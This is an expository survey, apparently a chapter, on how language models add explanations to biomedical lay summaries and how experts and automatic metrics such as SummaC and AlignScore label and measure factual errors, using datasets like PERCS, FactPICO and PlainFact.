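In *Elaborative Simplification*, Srikanth and Li (2020) named the practice of adding explanations while simplifying a text. They cite earlier research in which inserted explanations helped language learners and other readers, and unfamiliar concepts made a text harder to understand. Before language models, programs that simplified text mostly retrieved ready-made definitions. A definition might not fit the passage, but a person had written it and anyone could trace its source.

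A language model generates explanations from patterns it learned in training, without a record of which texts those patterns came from. The same process produces a correct explanation of whiplash and a false one of NSAIDs, and both sound equally confident.

Some researchers explicitly prompt models to add material. Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025), in *PERCS*, had GPT-4 summarise 500 biomedical abstracts for four kinds of reader and had two physicians correct the summaries. For lay readers, they instructed GPT-4 to write as a biology teacher would for tenth-grade students, define complex terms and include simple real-life examples. GPT-4's prompts in FactPICO had no such instructions and only described a fifth grader who wanted to know what the passage meant. GPT-4 still explained what whiplash is, which many fifth graders would not know.

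### Kinds of addition and how each goes wrong

A **definition** can be plainly false, or it can describe the wrong group of things. One abstract in PERCS concerned pregabalin, an antiepileptic drug that doctors also use for some kinds of chronic pain, including fibromyalgia. When Salvi and colleagues tested newer models on the dataset, GPT-4o defined antiepileptic drugs in general as "medicines used to treat seizures and chronic pain like fibromyalgia". The abstract says this only about pregabalin, and most antiepileptic drugs do not treat fibromyalgia. Salvi and colleagues praise this summary for preserving the original meaning, so the mistake is evidently easy to miss.

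A **replacement** substitutes a plain term for a technical one, as when Llama-2 wrote "wisdom teeth" for third molars. It is an error when the plain term means something else. August and colleagues used a paper about "nanorgs", which are living microbes that researchers had adapted to produce fuels and chemicals. GPT-3 called them "nanorobots". A member of August's team checked all 120 passages that GPT-3 wrote for the experiment and replaced 14 that contained incorrect information, but this error remained. Salvi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to connect each replacement to the original term in brackets, which offers some protection because a reader who doubts the plain word can look up the technical one.

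**Background facts** include what causes a disease, how common it is and how a treatment works. One error of this kind is the invented summary's false claim that NSAIDs kill nerves. Another, from Salvi and colleagues' guidelines, is calling a rare disorder common. Background can also be out of date, since a model's training data may be older than the article.

**Examples** added to explain a term can read as findings. In the pregabalin trial, healthy volunteers who took the drug had more complaints on a questionnaire about neurotoxicity (harmful effects on the nervous system). GPT-4o wrote that they experienced changes "like feeling foggy or having trouble focusing". Llama 3.1, given the same abstract, illustrated neurotoxicity with tiredness, poor concentration and memory problems. Such a questionnaire might reasonably cover all of these, but GPT-4o's wording makes its examples sound like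 what the volunteers reported.

**Advice** tells the reader what to do. Because it is neither true nor false, it is hard to classify with schemes for labelling errors. Salvi and colleagues distinguish eleven types of error, from wrong definitions to poor structure, but unwarranted advice is not among them. A physician using the scheme would have to label "ask your doctor for drug A" as another type, perhaps "jumping to conclusions".

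### Human writers add too

You and Guo's figure of 44% for human-written lay summaries comes from PlainFact, a dataset they built to study additions. They took 200 Cochrane lay summaries with their abstracts, choosing the ones that scored as most readable in a larger collection. Four annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences worked through the 2,740 sentences. Two of them labelled each summary separately, and another settled their disagreements. Every sentence received three labels:

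- **Sentence type.** Does the sentence contain information that the abstract does not state, paraphrase or imply? If so, it is an added explanation, and otherwise a rewording of the abstract.
- **Function.** Is it a definition, background, an example, a method or result, or something else?
- **Matching source sentence.** Which sentences of the abstract does it relate to? If there are none, the annotator writes "external".

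One summary explained that crystals in the joints cause gout and form when the blood contains too much uric acid. The annotators labelled this as an added explanation, background and external. Another sentence said that doctors have used drugs to lower blood pressure in patients with an acute event "such as heart attack or stroke". The annotators also labelled this as an added explanation, but they matched it to two sentences in the abstract, which mention acute cardiovascular events and the common use of such drugs.

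The functions were distributed as follows:

| Function | Added explanations | Rewordings of the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 533 | 329 |
| Method or result | 512 | 1,107 |
| Definition | 82 | 44 |
| Example | 10 | 3 |
| Other | 76 | 44 |
| Total | 1,213 | 1,527 |

About two thirds of the added explanations (66%) had no matching sentence, so nobody could check them against the abstract.

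Definitions and examples, which are what most people would call explanations, make up less than 8% of the additions, while methods and results make up 42%. Cochrane's authors wrote the summaries, and because they know the whole review, they can report results that did not fit into the abstract. You and Guo compared the summaries only with the abstracts, so they could not tell how many of the 512 sentences came from the body of the review, but most of them probably did.

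If a model has only the abstract and its summary contains a result that the abstract lacks, the model has either made the result up or reproduced it from its training data. The same label can therefore describe good practice in a human summary and a serious error in a model's.

PlainFact can't show how often human writers add something false, because You and Guo assumed that everything in the summaries was true, though they acknowledge that experts also make mistakes and oversimplify. They also chose the most readable summaries, so the share of added explanations may be different in ordinary ones.

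The annotators also found it hard to distinguish additions from rewordings. Their agreement on sentence type had a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed sentence described respiratory distress syndrome, a breathing disorder of newborns, as the leading cause of illness and death among babies born before 34 weeks of pregnancy. The abstract called it the most important cause in "preterm infants". One annotator labeled the sentence a rewording and the other an addition. The final label was addition because the abstract does not mention 34 weeks.

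### False additions in FactPICO

For model-written summaries, FactPICO does record whether the additions were true. Joseph and colleagues asked their two medical students to highlight every word, phrase or sentence that added to or modified the information in the abstract, to mark it as factual or not, and to explain why. These are the results for the 115 summaries by each model, all from 2023:

| Model | False additions | Summaries with at least one |
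|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 8 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 31.3% |
| Llama-2 | 57 | 38.3% |

The paper contradicts itself about the last column. In the table's caption, the percentages are shares of summaries, but in the text, GPT-4's 31.3% is a share of all additions. The caption is almost certainly right, because all three percentages correspond to whole numbers of summaries out of 115 (8, 36 and 44), whereas 53 is not 31.3% of any whole number.

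About one in three summaries by GPT-4 contained something false that the model had added. Alpaca's figure was much lower, but Alpaca mostly copied from the abstracts and added few explanations that could be wrong, so its lower figure is not evidence of better medical knowledge.

#### What counted as a false addition

Joseph and colleagues illustrate the additions with four types, two factual and two not, but do not say how common each type was.

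| Type | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary elaboration | Whiplash is "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard" | Factual |
| Substituting elaboration | "Wisdom teeth" for third molars | Factual |
| Nonsensical hallucination | Morphine injections could help "granny or grandpa" | Not factual |
| Jumping to conclusions | Raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones" | Not factual |

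The two false examples are advice (the morphine sentence) and a distorted finding (the raloxifene sentence), not wrong explanations. The morphine sentence makes sense, despite the name of its type. The raloxifene sentence counted as an addition because the instructions covered modified as well as new information. Salvi and colleagues' scheme also includes "jumping to conclusions" as a type of error, but physicians are to detect it by comparing the summary with the abstract, as they would a contradiction.

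The percentages in FactPICO therefore cover more than false explanations. They are best read as the share of summaries in which the model went beyond the abstract in a way that a medical student considered wrong. The share with a false definition or background fact must be smaller, but it is unknown.

The evidence for newer models is less direct. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), an automatic judge matched 98% of GPT-5.2's restated claims to the abstract, but only 64% of the model's explanations to passages from PubMed. An explanation without a matching passage may still be true.

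### Hard cases

#### True in general, wrong for this study

The whiplash trial compared botulinum toxin with a placebo. Suppose GPT-4 had also explained "placebo" as "a sugar pill". This would mislead readers about the trial, because doctors inject botulinum toxin and the placebo must therefore have been an injection too. A fact-checker could still approve the explanation, since many dictionaries and a medical textbook could support it.

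An added explanation can mislead readers when a study reports an exception to it. One abstract in PERCS describes 11 children who had low levels of C-reactive protein (CRP) in their blood although they had bacterial infections. The lay summary explains that this protein "usually increases in the body when there's an infection", which is true but is not in the quoted part of the abstract. Readers need this explanation to see why the low levels were surprising. But the summary must also say clearly that these children were different, or readers would learn the opposite of what the study reported.

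An addition can also bias how readers interpret the result. A summary of the invented trial might begin with "NSAIDs ease the pain of arthritis", which is true of many NSAIDs. A reader who then learned that pain fell by 2.1 points with drug A would naturally conclude that the trial had confirmed this statement, although the trial left the question open.

#### Too loose to be right

Salvi and colleagues list "painkillers" as an incorrect replacement for "anti-inflammatory drugs". The word is defensible for drug A, which is an NSAID, because NSAIDs relieve pain. But "painkillers" also includes paracetamol and morphine, which work differently and have different risks. A patient whose doctor has warned against NSAIDs because of a stomach ulcer would not recognise from the word "painkiller" that drug A is an NSAID. Steroids are also anti-inflammatory drugs, and calling them "painkillers" would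 be wrong.

Yet every simplification is somewhat imprecise. In PERCS, the summaries for lay readers describe CRP as "a protein used to check for bacterial infection", while those for students preparing for medical school describe it as a substance that the liver produces in response to inflammation. The lay version omits that CRP also rises with inflammation from other causes, so a reader might take a high level as proof of a bacterial infection. The physicians who reviewed the dataset still accepted it. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to know what the study was about, but less so for a parent trying to interpret a child's blood test. Whether a simplification is too imprecise depends on what the reader will do with it, so it can't be determined by checking the summary against the abstract or a textbook.

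#### Advice without a result behind it

The advice to ask for drug A has no basis in the invented trial. The morphine advice is harder to judge, because the abstract cautiously favoured morphine. But the abstract compared groups of patients, while GPT-4 suggested what might help somebody's grandmother, which depends on things the trial could not have measured, such as her other illnesses and medicines. A model summarising an abstract lacks the other studies and the knowledge of the patient that good advice usually needs.

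### Should a true addition count as an error?

One can defensibly count every statement the source does not support as an error, even if it is true, or count only those that are false or misleading.

The strict rule has practical advantages. Checkers can apply it without medical knowledge, by carefully comparing the summary with the article. It also protects readers from claims that nobody can trace to a source, which FactPICO suggests were a real danger with the models of 2023. Finally, the rule matches what readers expect. They tend to assume that everything in a summary of a study comes from the study, so they may mistake even a true addition for one of the trial's findings.

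Counting every explanation that is not in the article as an error would discourage explanations that patients need, and an accurate summary doesn't help patients who can't understand it. Under this rule, 44% of the sentences in 200 PlainFact summaries that Cochrane had published for the public would be errors. A model trained to follow the rule would write summaries like Alpaca's, which were accurate but slightly harder to read than the abstracts.

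The strict rule also requires someone to decide what counts as an addition, which may be no easier than deciding whether an addition is true. In the FactPICO summaries that both students labelled, their agreement on which sentences contained additions was 0.65 on a version of the kappa scale, compared with 0.86 on whether an addition was true. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it covers only the 48 additions that both students had noticed.

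Salvi and colleagues take the lenient view that a correct explanation is not an error, even if the abstract does not contain it. Their guidelines reserve "hallucination" for content that neither the abstract nor general medical knowledge supports, such as the mention of an unrelated drug. This definition is narrower than the one used here. It lets summaries include the explanations readers need, but someone with medical training has to check every addition. August and colleagues consider such checking necessary in any case. They propose that experts choose among several generated versions and verify the text before publication, but someone who pastes an abstract into a chatbot has no such expert.

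The lenient rule would also accept some false claims about the study if it applied to every sentence. "Drug A eases knee pain" would pass whenever another trial had shown that drug A works, even if the study being summarized had not.

It makes more sense to apply different tests to different kinds of statement. A statement about what this study did or found should have support in the source, whatever other research has shown. A statement about the world in general, such as what whiplash is, should be true and fit the study. Summaries should leave out advice, as Cochrane requires for treatments. Salvi and colleagues' guidelines come close to this. Under them, physicians check contradictions, wrong numbers and overstated conclusions against the abstract, and check definitions, replacements and background against their own medical knowledge.

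This distinction helps readers as well as checkers only if the wording shows which statements come from the article and which do not. The sentence "Other NSAIDs are known to ease arthritis pain, but this trial did not settle whether drug A does" includes a fact from outside the abstract, but a reader can see that the fact did not come from the trial. The reader also learns why the trial's own result is uncertain.

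## How experts label the errors

Researchers hire annotators to check a summary's statements about the study against the article, and its statements about the world against medical knowledge. Annotators therefore have to read both texts and know some medicine. They follow an annotation scheme, which is a set of labels with instructions for applying them. The scheme largely determines how many errors they find. In the invented summary of drug A, three, four or all five sentences count as wrong, depending on the scheme.

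### What gets a label

Annotators can label a whole summary, a sentence, a span (any stretch of words they highlight), an element of the trial such as its comparator, or an atomic claim (a single checkable statement split from a sentence). Sentence 2 of the invented summary contains three atomic claims: 120 people took part, they took drug A or a dummy pill, and they did so for 12 weeks. If the other four sentences contain one claim each, the abstract fails to support four of the seven claims. The error rate is then 57% by claim, 80% by sentence (four of five) and 100% by summary (one of one), so error rates from different datasets are comparable only if the units match.

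Labelling whole summaries is quick but gives little detail about their errors. *Towards Understanding LLM Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries* (Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-point factuality scale that defines each score. A summary scores 3 if it is accurate apart from frequent minor problems, such as typos, incorrect figures and missing key details, so the score alone doesn't show which of these problems it has.

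Spans show exactly where an error is, but annotators often disagree about where it begins and ends, so researchers may collect spans but compare the annotations only at the sentence level. Joseph and colleagues did this for the additions in FactPICO, and Salvi and colleagues did it for every type of error in PERCS.

Omissions are hard to label when experts mark parts of the summary, because a missing side effect has no text to highlight. FactPICO avoids this problem by labelling elements of the trial instead.

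### What annotators may consult, and who they are

Annotators who may use only the source need no medical training. For *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers compare each simplified sentence with its original. To qualify, a worker had to label at least 75% of ten test pairs correctly.

Judging additions takes more knowledge. In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) asked ten annotators to flag anything contrary to "general knowledge". The annotators included master's students in translation and technical writing, and the texts came from medicine, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. They found such an error in only 23 of 2,659 sentences. The systems may have added few false facts, but a translation student may also miss an error such as the claim that NSAIDs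 kill nerves.

The undergraduates who used the five-point scale studied computer science and had taken biology only up to tenth grade. Salvi and colleagues accept that such raters can't be expected to notice when a model adds a wrong definition, so the factuality scores measure only how well a summary agrees with the abstract. For PERCS, they employed two practising physicians instead.

Even trained annotators make judgements that their labels don't show, so FactPICO includes a written reason for each mark. In one case, a medical student marked the intervention as accurate although the summary had left out bupivacaine, a drug that patients received along with the study treatments. The student wrote that the omission "doesn't seem very important", but another evaluator could reasonably have marked it down.

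### The lists of error types

#### Three kinds of change

Devaraj and colleagues classify changes as insertions, deletions and substitutions. Changing a shelter's 100 cats and 200 dogs to 200 of each, for example, is a substitution. The three categories cover nearly every way in which a sentence can change, but they don't separate good changes from bad ones. Adding an explanation of whiplash and adding a false claim about NSAIDs both count as insertions. Devaraj and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "error" for all three categories though some changes may be acceptable.

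Changes in certainty fit the categories poorly. In one medical example from Devaraj and colleagues, the original sentence reported "no difference" in operating time or complication rates. A model rewrote it to say that there was not enough evidence to tell whether there was an important difference. Rewrites that change certainty usually claim more than the original, but this one claimed less. Devaraj and colleagues class the change as an insertion, although it could equally be called a substitution of one conclusion for another.

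#### Eleven types for physicians

The list in PERCS is much closer to the errors that matter in a lay summary. Salvi and colleagues divide its eleven types into four groups:

- **New information:** incorrect definitions, incorrect synonyms and incorrect background.
- **Inference:** contradiction, omission, jumping to conclusions, misinterpretation and entity errors (wrong names, numbers or doses).
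- **Structure and readability:** poor organisation, and language that is too hard or too simple for the reader.
- **Hallucination:** fabricated or irrelevant content.

The guidelines given to the physicians add a twelfth type, grammatical errors. For each error, the physicians highlighted the segment, tagged it and proposed a correction.

PERCS provides a good list of errors but no error rates. Salvi and colleagues do not report how often the physicians used each tag, and the dataset they describe contains only the corrected summaries. With those counts, PERCS could have been the best available evidence on which errors GPT-4 makes in lay summaries.

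#### Fourteen labels for simplified science

Vendeville and colleagues built a list for simplified scientific text in general. Seven of its fourteen labels concern fluency or formatting, such as repeated sentences and stray pieces of the prompt. The rest concern content, and Vendeville and colleagues define most of them with sets of facts. Let S be the facts in the source, G the facts in the generated text and I the facts that are important for the intended reader. Then:

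- **Loss of informative content** is a fact in S and I but not in G.
- **Clarification** is a fact in G and I but not in S. It does not count as an error.
- **Out-of-scope generation** is a new fact in G that is not in I.

Vendeville and colleagues' list is the only one of the three with a separate category, clarification, for true and useful explanations. Whether an explanation qualifies depends on I, whose contents they leave to be settled for each audience. Their instructions also give "more information" as an example of out-of-scope generation. Two annotators could therefore both follow the instructions and still disagree about the sentence on osteoarthritis, with one accepting it as a clarification and the other flagging it.

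Several labels also overlap. The instructions give the same example under both overgeneralisation and loss of informative content. In it, the finding that aspirin reduced the risk of heart attack in patients over 50 but not in younger people is simplified to "It reduces the risk of heart attack". The example fits both labels because leaving out the age limit makes the claim broader.

The SimpleText track, a yearly competition in simplifying scientific text, adopted the fourteen labels in 2025 to test whether programs could classify errors (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2*). In a separate task, programs had to identify "spurious" sentences, and the correct answers came from an automatic rule instead of annotators. The rule counted a sentence as spurious if more than 10% of its words and punctuation marks had no match in the source, and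 about 90% of the sentences exceeded that threshold. In one abstract labelled this way, little had changed except "propose the" to "suggest that" and "design an enhancement to" to "found that". The second change does alter the meaning, but the rule would also flag a harmless synonym.

#### What the lists leave out

| Scheme | Texts | Who labels | Labels | What has no label of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
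| Devaraj and colleagues | Sentences from Wikipedia and news | Crowd workers | Insertion, deletion, substitution, each with a severity | False additions, as opposed to true ones; advice |
| PERCS | 2,000 summaries of medical abstracts | Two physicians | Eleven types in four groups | Advice; true additions; severity |
| Vendeville and colleagues, also used by SimpleText | 2,659 sentences from scientific abstracts | Ten annotators, including translation students | Fourteen types in four groups | Invented results; severity |
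| SimpleText's automatic rule | Sentences from earlier competitors | A program | Spurious or not | Omissions; the kind of error; rewording, as opposed to adding |

Suppose a summary claimed that drug A also improved sleep, which neither the abstract nor general knowledge contradicts. Under the fourteen labels, this invented result would probably count as out-of-scope generation. The instructions illustrate that label with a digression about a television series featuring a self-driving car, which would be much less dangerous in a medical summary than an invented result.

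None of the lists has a label for spin that a summary copies from the article's abstract. Vendeville and colleagues explicitly assume that the source is true.

### How serious an error is

Of these lists, only the one by Devaraj and colleagues grades severity. A change gets 0 if it is trivial, 1 if it is not trivial but keeps the main idea, and 2 if it loses the main idea, while gibberish gets -1. One simplified sentence got a 2 because it dropped the phrase "in the Modified Version" from a permission to add cover texts to a document, so the permission also covered the unmodified version.

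On this scale, 43% of the sentence pairs from a collection of professionally simplified news stories had a level 2 deletion. This figure may overstate how much information the editors removed, since they could have moved some of it to a neighbouring sentence, where it would be missed when comparing single pairs.

An error's effect on the main idea is also a poor guide to medical harm. The main idea of the drug A trial is its result for pain, so an annotator might give the omission of nausea a 1, even though a patient with a sensitive stomach might care about it more than anything else in the abstract. With PERCS, a serious error and a minor one could get the same tag. Its example of an entity error is a dose of 50 mg reported in place of 5 mg, but a misspelt drug name could also be tagged as an entity error.

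### The invented summary under different schemes

The table shows one reasonable way to label the summary of drug A. The two columns after the text give simple labels for each sentence. Labels in the first column are based only on the source, while those in the second also allow true information that isn't in the source.

| Part of the summary | Source only | True additions accepted | Devaraj and colleagues | PERCS | Fourteen labels |
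|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Osteoarthritis wears down the cushioning | Unsupported | Accepted | Insertion | No error | Clarification, or out-of-scope generation |
| 2. 120 people took drug A or a dummy pill | Supported | Accepted | Minor deletion | No error | No error |
| 3. NSAIDs kill nerves | Unsupported | Error | Insertion | Incorrect background | Factuality hallucination |
| 4. Drug A eases knee pain | Unsupported | Error | Substitution | Jumping to conclusions | Overgeneralisation |
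| 5. Ask your doctor for drug A | Unsupported | Error | Insertion | No exact label | Out-of-scope generation |
| Nausea is missing | Not labelled | Not labelled | Deletion | Omission | Loss of informative content |

If experts accept only the source as evidence, four of the five sentences are unsupported. Three errors remain if they also accept true information that the source doesn't contain. Neither method records that the summary omits nausea.

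An evaluator using FactPICO's questions would give the result for nausea a 1 (not mentioned) and the result for pain a 2 (inaccurate). The evaluator would also find a gap when answering the question about the population, because the summary explains osteoarthritis and reports that 120 people took the drug without stating that they had it.

A yes-or-no label for the whole summary would record only that it contains an error. The label would stay the same if someone corrected sentences 3 and 4 but left the advice in. SimpleText's automatic rule, applied by matching words, would flag all five sentences. It would flag sentence 2, which is correct, because two of its twelve words, "dummy" and "pill", don't appear in the abstract.

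### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually have two or more people label some of the same texts, to check whether the labels depend on who assigns them. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which they choose the same label. This can be misleading when errors are rare, because two annotators who mark almost everything as correct will agree most of the time even if they disagree on the difficult sentences.

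Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) gives the usual formula:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. By convention, researchers call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

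FareBio, the dataset of model-written lay summaries by Fang and colleagues, shows how much the correction matters. Two doctors agreed on 94% of the sentences, but kappa was only 0.48. The following counts for 1,000 sentences are invented to fit those two figures:

| | Doctor B: error | Doctor B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: error | 31 | 30 | 61 |
| Doctor A: no error | 30 | 909 | 939 |
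| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

1. The doctors agree on 31 + 909 = 940 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.94.
2. Each marks 6.1% of sentences as errors. By chance, both would mark the same sentence as an error with probability 0.061 × 0.061, or about 0.004, and as correct with probability 0.939 × 0.939, or about 0.882. Chance agreement is therefore a little over 88%.
3. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.885) / (1 − 0.885), or about 0.48.

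In this example, at least one doctor saw an error in 91 sentences, and both saw one in only 31. If doctor B had marked every sentence as correct without reading any, the two would still have agreed on 939 sentences, but kappa would have been 0.

### Why agreement differs so much between datasets

Published figures range from almost no agreement beyond chance to almost perfect agreement:

| Dataset | What annotators decided | Statistic | Agreement |
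|---|---|---|---|
| Vendeville and colleagues | Whether a sentence has an information error | Fleiss' kappa | 0.02 |
| Vendeville and colleagues | Whether it has a simplification error | Fleiss' kappa | 0.26 |
| Devaraj and colleagues | Severity of substitutions | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.20 |
| Devaraj and colleagues | Severity of deletions | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.64 |
| PlainFact | Whether a sentence rewords or adds | Cohen's kappa | 0.43 |
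| FareBio | Errors in each sentence | Cohen's kappa | 0.48 |
| FactPICO | How accurate each result is | Randolph's kappa | 0.47 |
| FactPICO | How accurate each PICO element is | Randolph's kappa | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| FactPICO | Whether an addition is true | Randolph's kappa | 0.86 |
| PERCS | Type of error in each sentence | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.99 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and can penalize small disagreements less than large ones. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps in agreement between them to a single cause, but several causes are apparent.

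#### The statistic

FactPICO uses Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of available labels and ignores how often annotators use each one. With two labels, chance agreement is always 50%. If the FareBio doctors had chosen between two labels, their 94% agreement would give a Randolph's kappa of (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.88, instead of 0.48. FactPICO's kappa of 0.86 for whether an addition is true corresponds to about 93% raw agreement, so it doesn't show that its medical students agreed better than FareBio's doctors.

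The 0.47 for results also makes the students' agreement look worse than it was. With four possible marks, it means they gave the same mark to about 60% of the results, and the calculation counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement.

#### Rare errors

PlainFact and FareBio have similar kappas but very different raw agreement. The two labels in PlainFact are almost equally common, so chance agreement is only about 51%. The kappa of 0.43 that You and Guo report therefore corresponds to agreement on roughly 72% of sentences, compared with FareBio's 94%. FareBio's kappa is similar despite its higher raw agreement because it has few errors, which makes chance agreement high.

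The same effect appears within a single study by Devaraj and colleagues. At least two of the three crowd workers chose the same label for 95% of substitution judgements and 96% of deletion judgements, yet alpha was 0.20 for substitutions and 0.64 for deletions. Devaraj and colleagues suggest that the low alpha for substitutions may be due to their rarity. Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because when most workers saw a problem, a majority chose the same label for 92% of deletions but only 74% of substitutions.

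#### Practice and discussion

The medical students who labelled FactPICO agreed poorly on the PICO elements at first. Joseph and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 30 summaries. After 30 more, the students still disagreed about populations and outcomes, so the researchers had them discuss the worst cases and reach a consensus. The students then labelled 15 new summaries separately. Kappa for the intervention was 0.80 on these 15, compared with 0.59 on all 75 summaries that both students had labelled.

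Discussion probably helped, since agreement was higher for all four elements. But with only 15 summaries, a single changed mark moves kappa by almost 0.09, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The physicians who worked on PERCS also practiced on 32 summaries in two rounds and met to settle their differences. They then reached an alpha of 0.992 on 40 summaries containing 420 sentences. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain such a high score for a task with eleven overlapping types of error, and the way alpha was calculated may also have raised it. Salvi and colleagues report 0.995 for the 137 sentences written for lay readers. If each sentence had one label and every mismatch counted in full, a single disagreement would have lowered alpha to 0.993 or less. The score must therefore include partial credit or an average over several labels, but Salvi and colleagues do not explain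 which.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee correct labels. Two annotators who both believe that NSAIDs kill nerves will agree perfectly that sentence 3 is fine.

#### The question itself

Annotators disagree on some questions because the questions themselves are difficult. For *MAPLE*, a dataset published in 2026, annotators selected the sentences of medical abstracts that describe each of 16 aspects of a study. Their agreement (kappa) was at least 0.93 for funding, registration and blinding, which abstracts state almost word for word, but only 0.44 for the comparator, which can be hard to identify in trials of combined treatments. Annotators who can't agree on which group is the comparator will also struggle to agree on whether a summary describes it correctly.

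Rarity is less likely to explain the 0.02 for information errors, because Vendeville and colleagues chose the 104 test cases to represent every type of error. Unclear labels are a more likely cause. The instructions for overspecification, which means replacing a general term with one that is too specific, repeat the list of signs given for overgeneralisation, its opposite. Some annotators also labelled the same case differently when they saw it again. Eight cases appeared twice, and two of the five annotators were perfectly consistent, but one had a consistency rate of only 0.56. In their account of the competition, Vendeville and colleagues say that the labels often overlap and can be subtle even for people.

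Scores for whole summaries can be just as unstable. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020), a doctor and a researcher scored how well machine-written summaries matched the findings of Cochrane reviews. Their agreement on factuality, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for close scores, was 0.535 on a pilot set but 0.04 on a later set, where the researcher's scores averaged 1.62 points higher than the doctor's. The research team examined the disagreements and found most of them reasonable.

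## How automatic checks work

Expert labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers have written programs that score summaries automatically. Most of these metrics split a summary into pieces, check whether another text supports each piece, and average the results. They differ mainly in how large the pieces are and which text they check against. Those two choices largely determine which errors in the drug A summary a metric could catch.

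### Why similarity is not accuracy

ROUGE and BERTScore usually compare a summary with a reference summary that a person wrote for the same article. ROUGE counts shared words. BERTScore compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words in context, so synonyms can match. Neither metric tests whether a statement is true or whether the source supports it. Suppose the reference is "It is unclear whether drug A eases knee pain". The unsupported sentence "Drug A eases knee pain" shares five words with it in the same order and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.71. "The trial could not tell if the drug helps sore knees" is correct, but it shares only the word "drug" and gets 0.10.

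BERTScore would probably narrow that gap, but it is sensitive to length. Joseph and colleagues used it to compare the reasons experts and models gave for their marks. An expert's short note that the placebo was mentioned and a long Llama-2 explanation that made the same point could score as low as -0.182, mostly because their lengths differed.

Studies of lay summaries still report both scores. *Abstracts or full text?* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026) uses them to measure relevance, and measures factual consistency with programs that compare the summary with the source. The two kinds of score can rank models differently. When two small models summarised eLife abstracts without seeing any example summaries, Qwen3.5 got the higher ROUGE score (0.31, compared with 0.23 for MobileLLM-Pro), but MobileLLM-Pro did much better on SummaC, a source-based check (0.89 compared with 0.52). The paper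 also averages eleven metrics into an overall score. Only three of these measure factual consistency, so a summariser can rank high overall mainly because its summaries are readable and resemble the references.

### Entailment checks

One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Programs for natural language inference (NLI) take two texts and estimate three probabilities: that the first entails the second, that it contradicts the second, and that it does neither.

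The obvious way to use such a program is to give it the whole article and the whole summary, but this works badly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, describe a case in which an NLI program put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although the document did not support one of the summary's three sentences. They attribute such failures to the training data, which consists mostly of pairs of single sentences. SummaC therefore works on sentences:

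1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Run every pair through the NLI program and record E(i, j), the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability.
4. Average these over the N sentences of the summary.

> SummaC score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

In Laban and colleagues' example, the best matches for the summary's three sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary's score was their average, 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would have been 0.985.

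The abstract for drug A has three sentences, which cover the participants, pain and nausea. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how the calculation would go:

| Summary sentence | Participants | Pain | Nausea | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Osteoarthritis wears down the cushioning | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2. 120 people took drug A or a dummy pill | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
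| 3. NSAIDs kill nerves | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4. Drug A eases knee pain | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 5. Ask your doctor for drug A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The average is 0.35. The true explanation in sentence 1 scores about as low as the false one in sentence 3, and deleting the true one would raise the average to 0.43. Laban and colleagues accept this result and call a summary with true added background "accurate but inconsistent".

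Sentence 4 gets a high score in the table because an NLI program could easily misclassify it as supported by the abstract. The abstract does report that pain fell further with drug A, and the program would have to interpret the 95% interval to detect that the benefit is unproven. Omitting nausea doesn't affect the score, because SummaC only checks whether each sentence of the summary has a match in the abstract.

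Comparing single sentences also causes some false alarms. "About 12% of people on drug A felt sick" is correct, but no single sentence in the abstract entails it, because the first gives the 60 people per group and the third gives the 7 cases of nausea.

Laban and colleagues built a second version, SummaC-Conv, because a maximum depends on a single number, which may be a fluke. SummaC-Conv sorts all the entailment probabilities for a summary sentence into 50 bins and counts how many fall into each. A small trained component then turns the counts into a score.

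#### Larger and smaller pieces

*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore, which also takes the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results. But AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, and its scoring model was trained on seven kinds of task, including question answering, fact verification and paraphrase. The abstracts in FactPICO average 344 tokens, so many of them would fit into a single chunk, which would then include both numbers needed to check the 12%.

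Dependency-arc entailment (DAE) checks much smaller pieces, the grammatical links between words. In "Drug A eases knee pain", one link connects "eases" to "Drug A" and another connects it to "pain". The program estimates the probability that the source supports each link. Joseph and colleagues used the lowest of these probabilities as the score for the whole summary. One poorly supported link can therefore give a long and otherwise correct summary a low score, whereas in an average the correct sentences would hide it.

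### Question-answering checks

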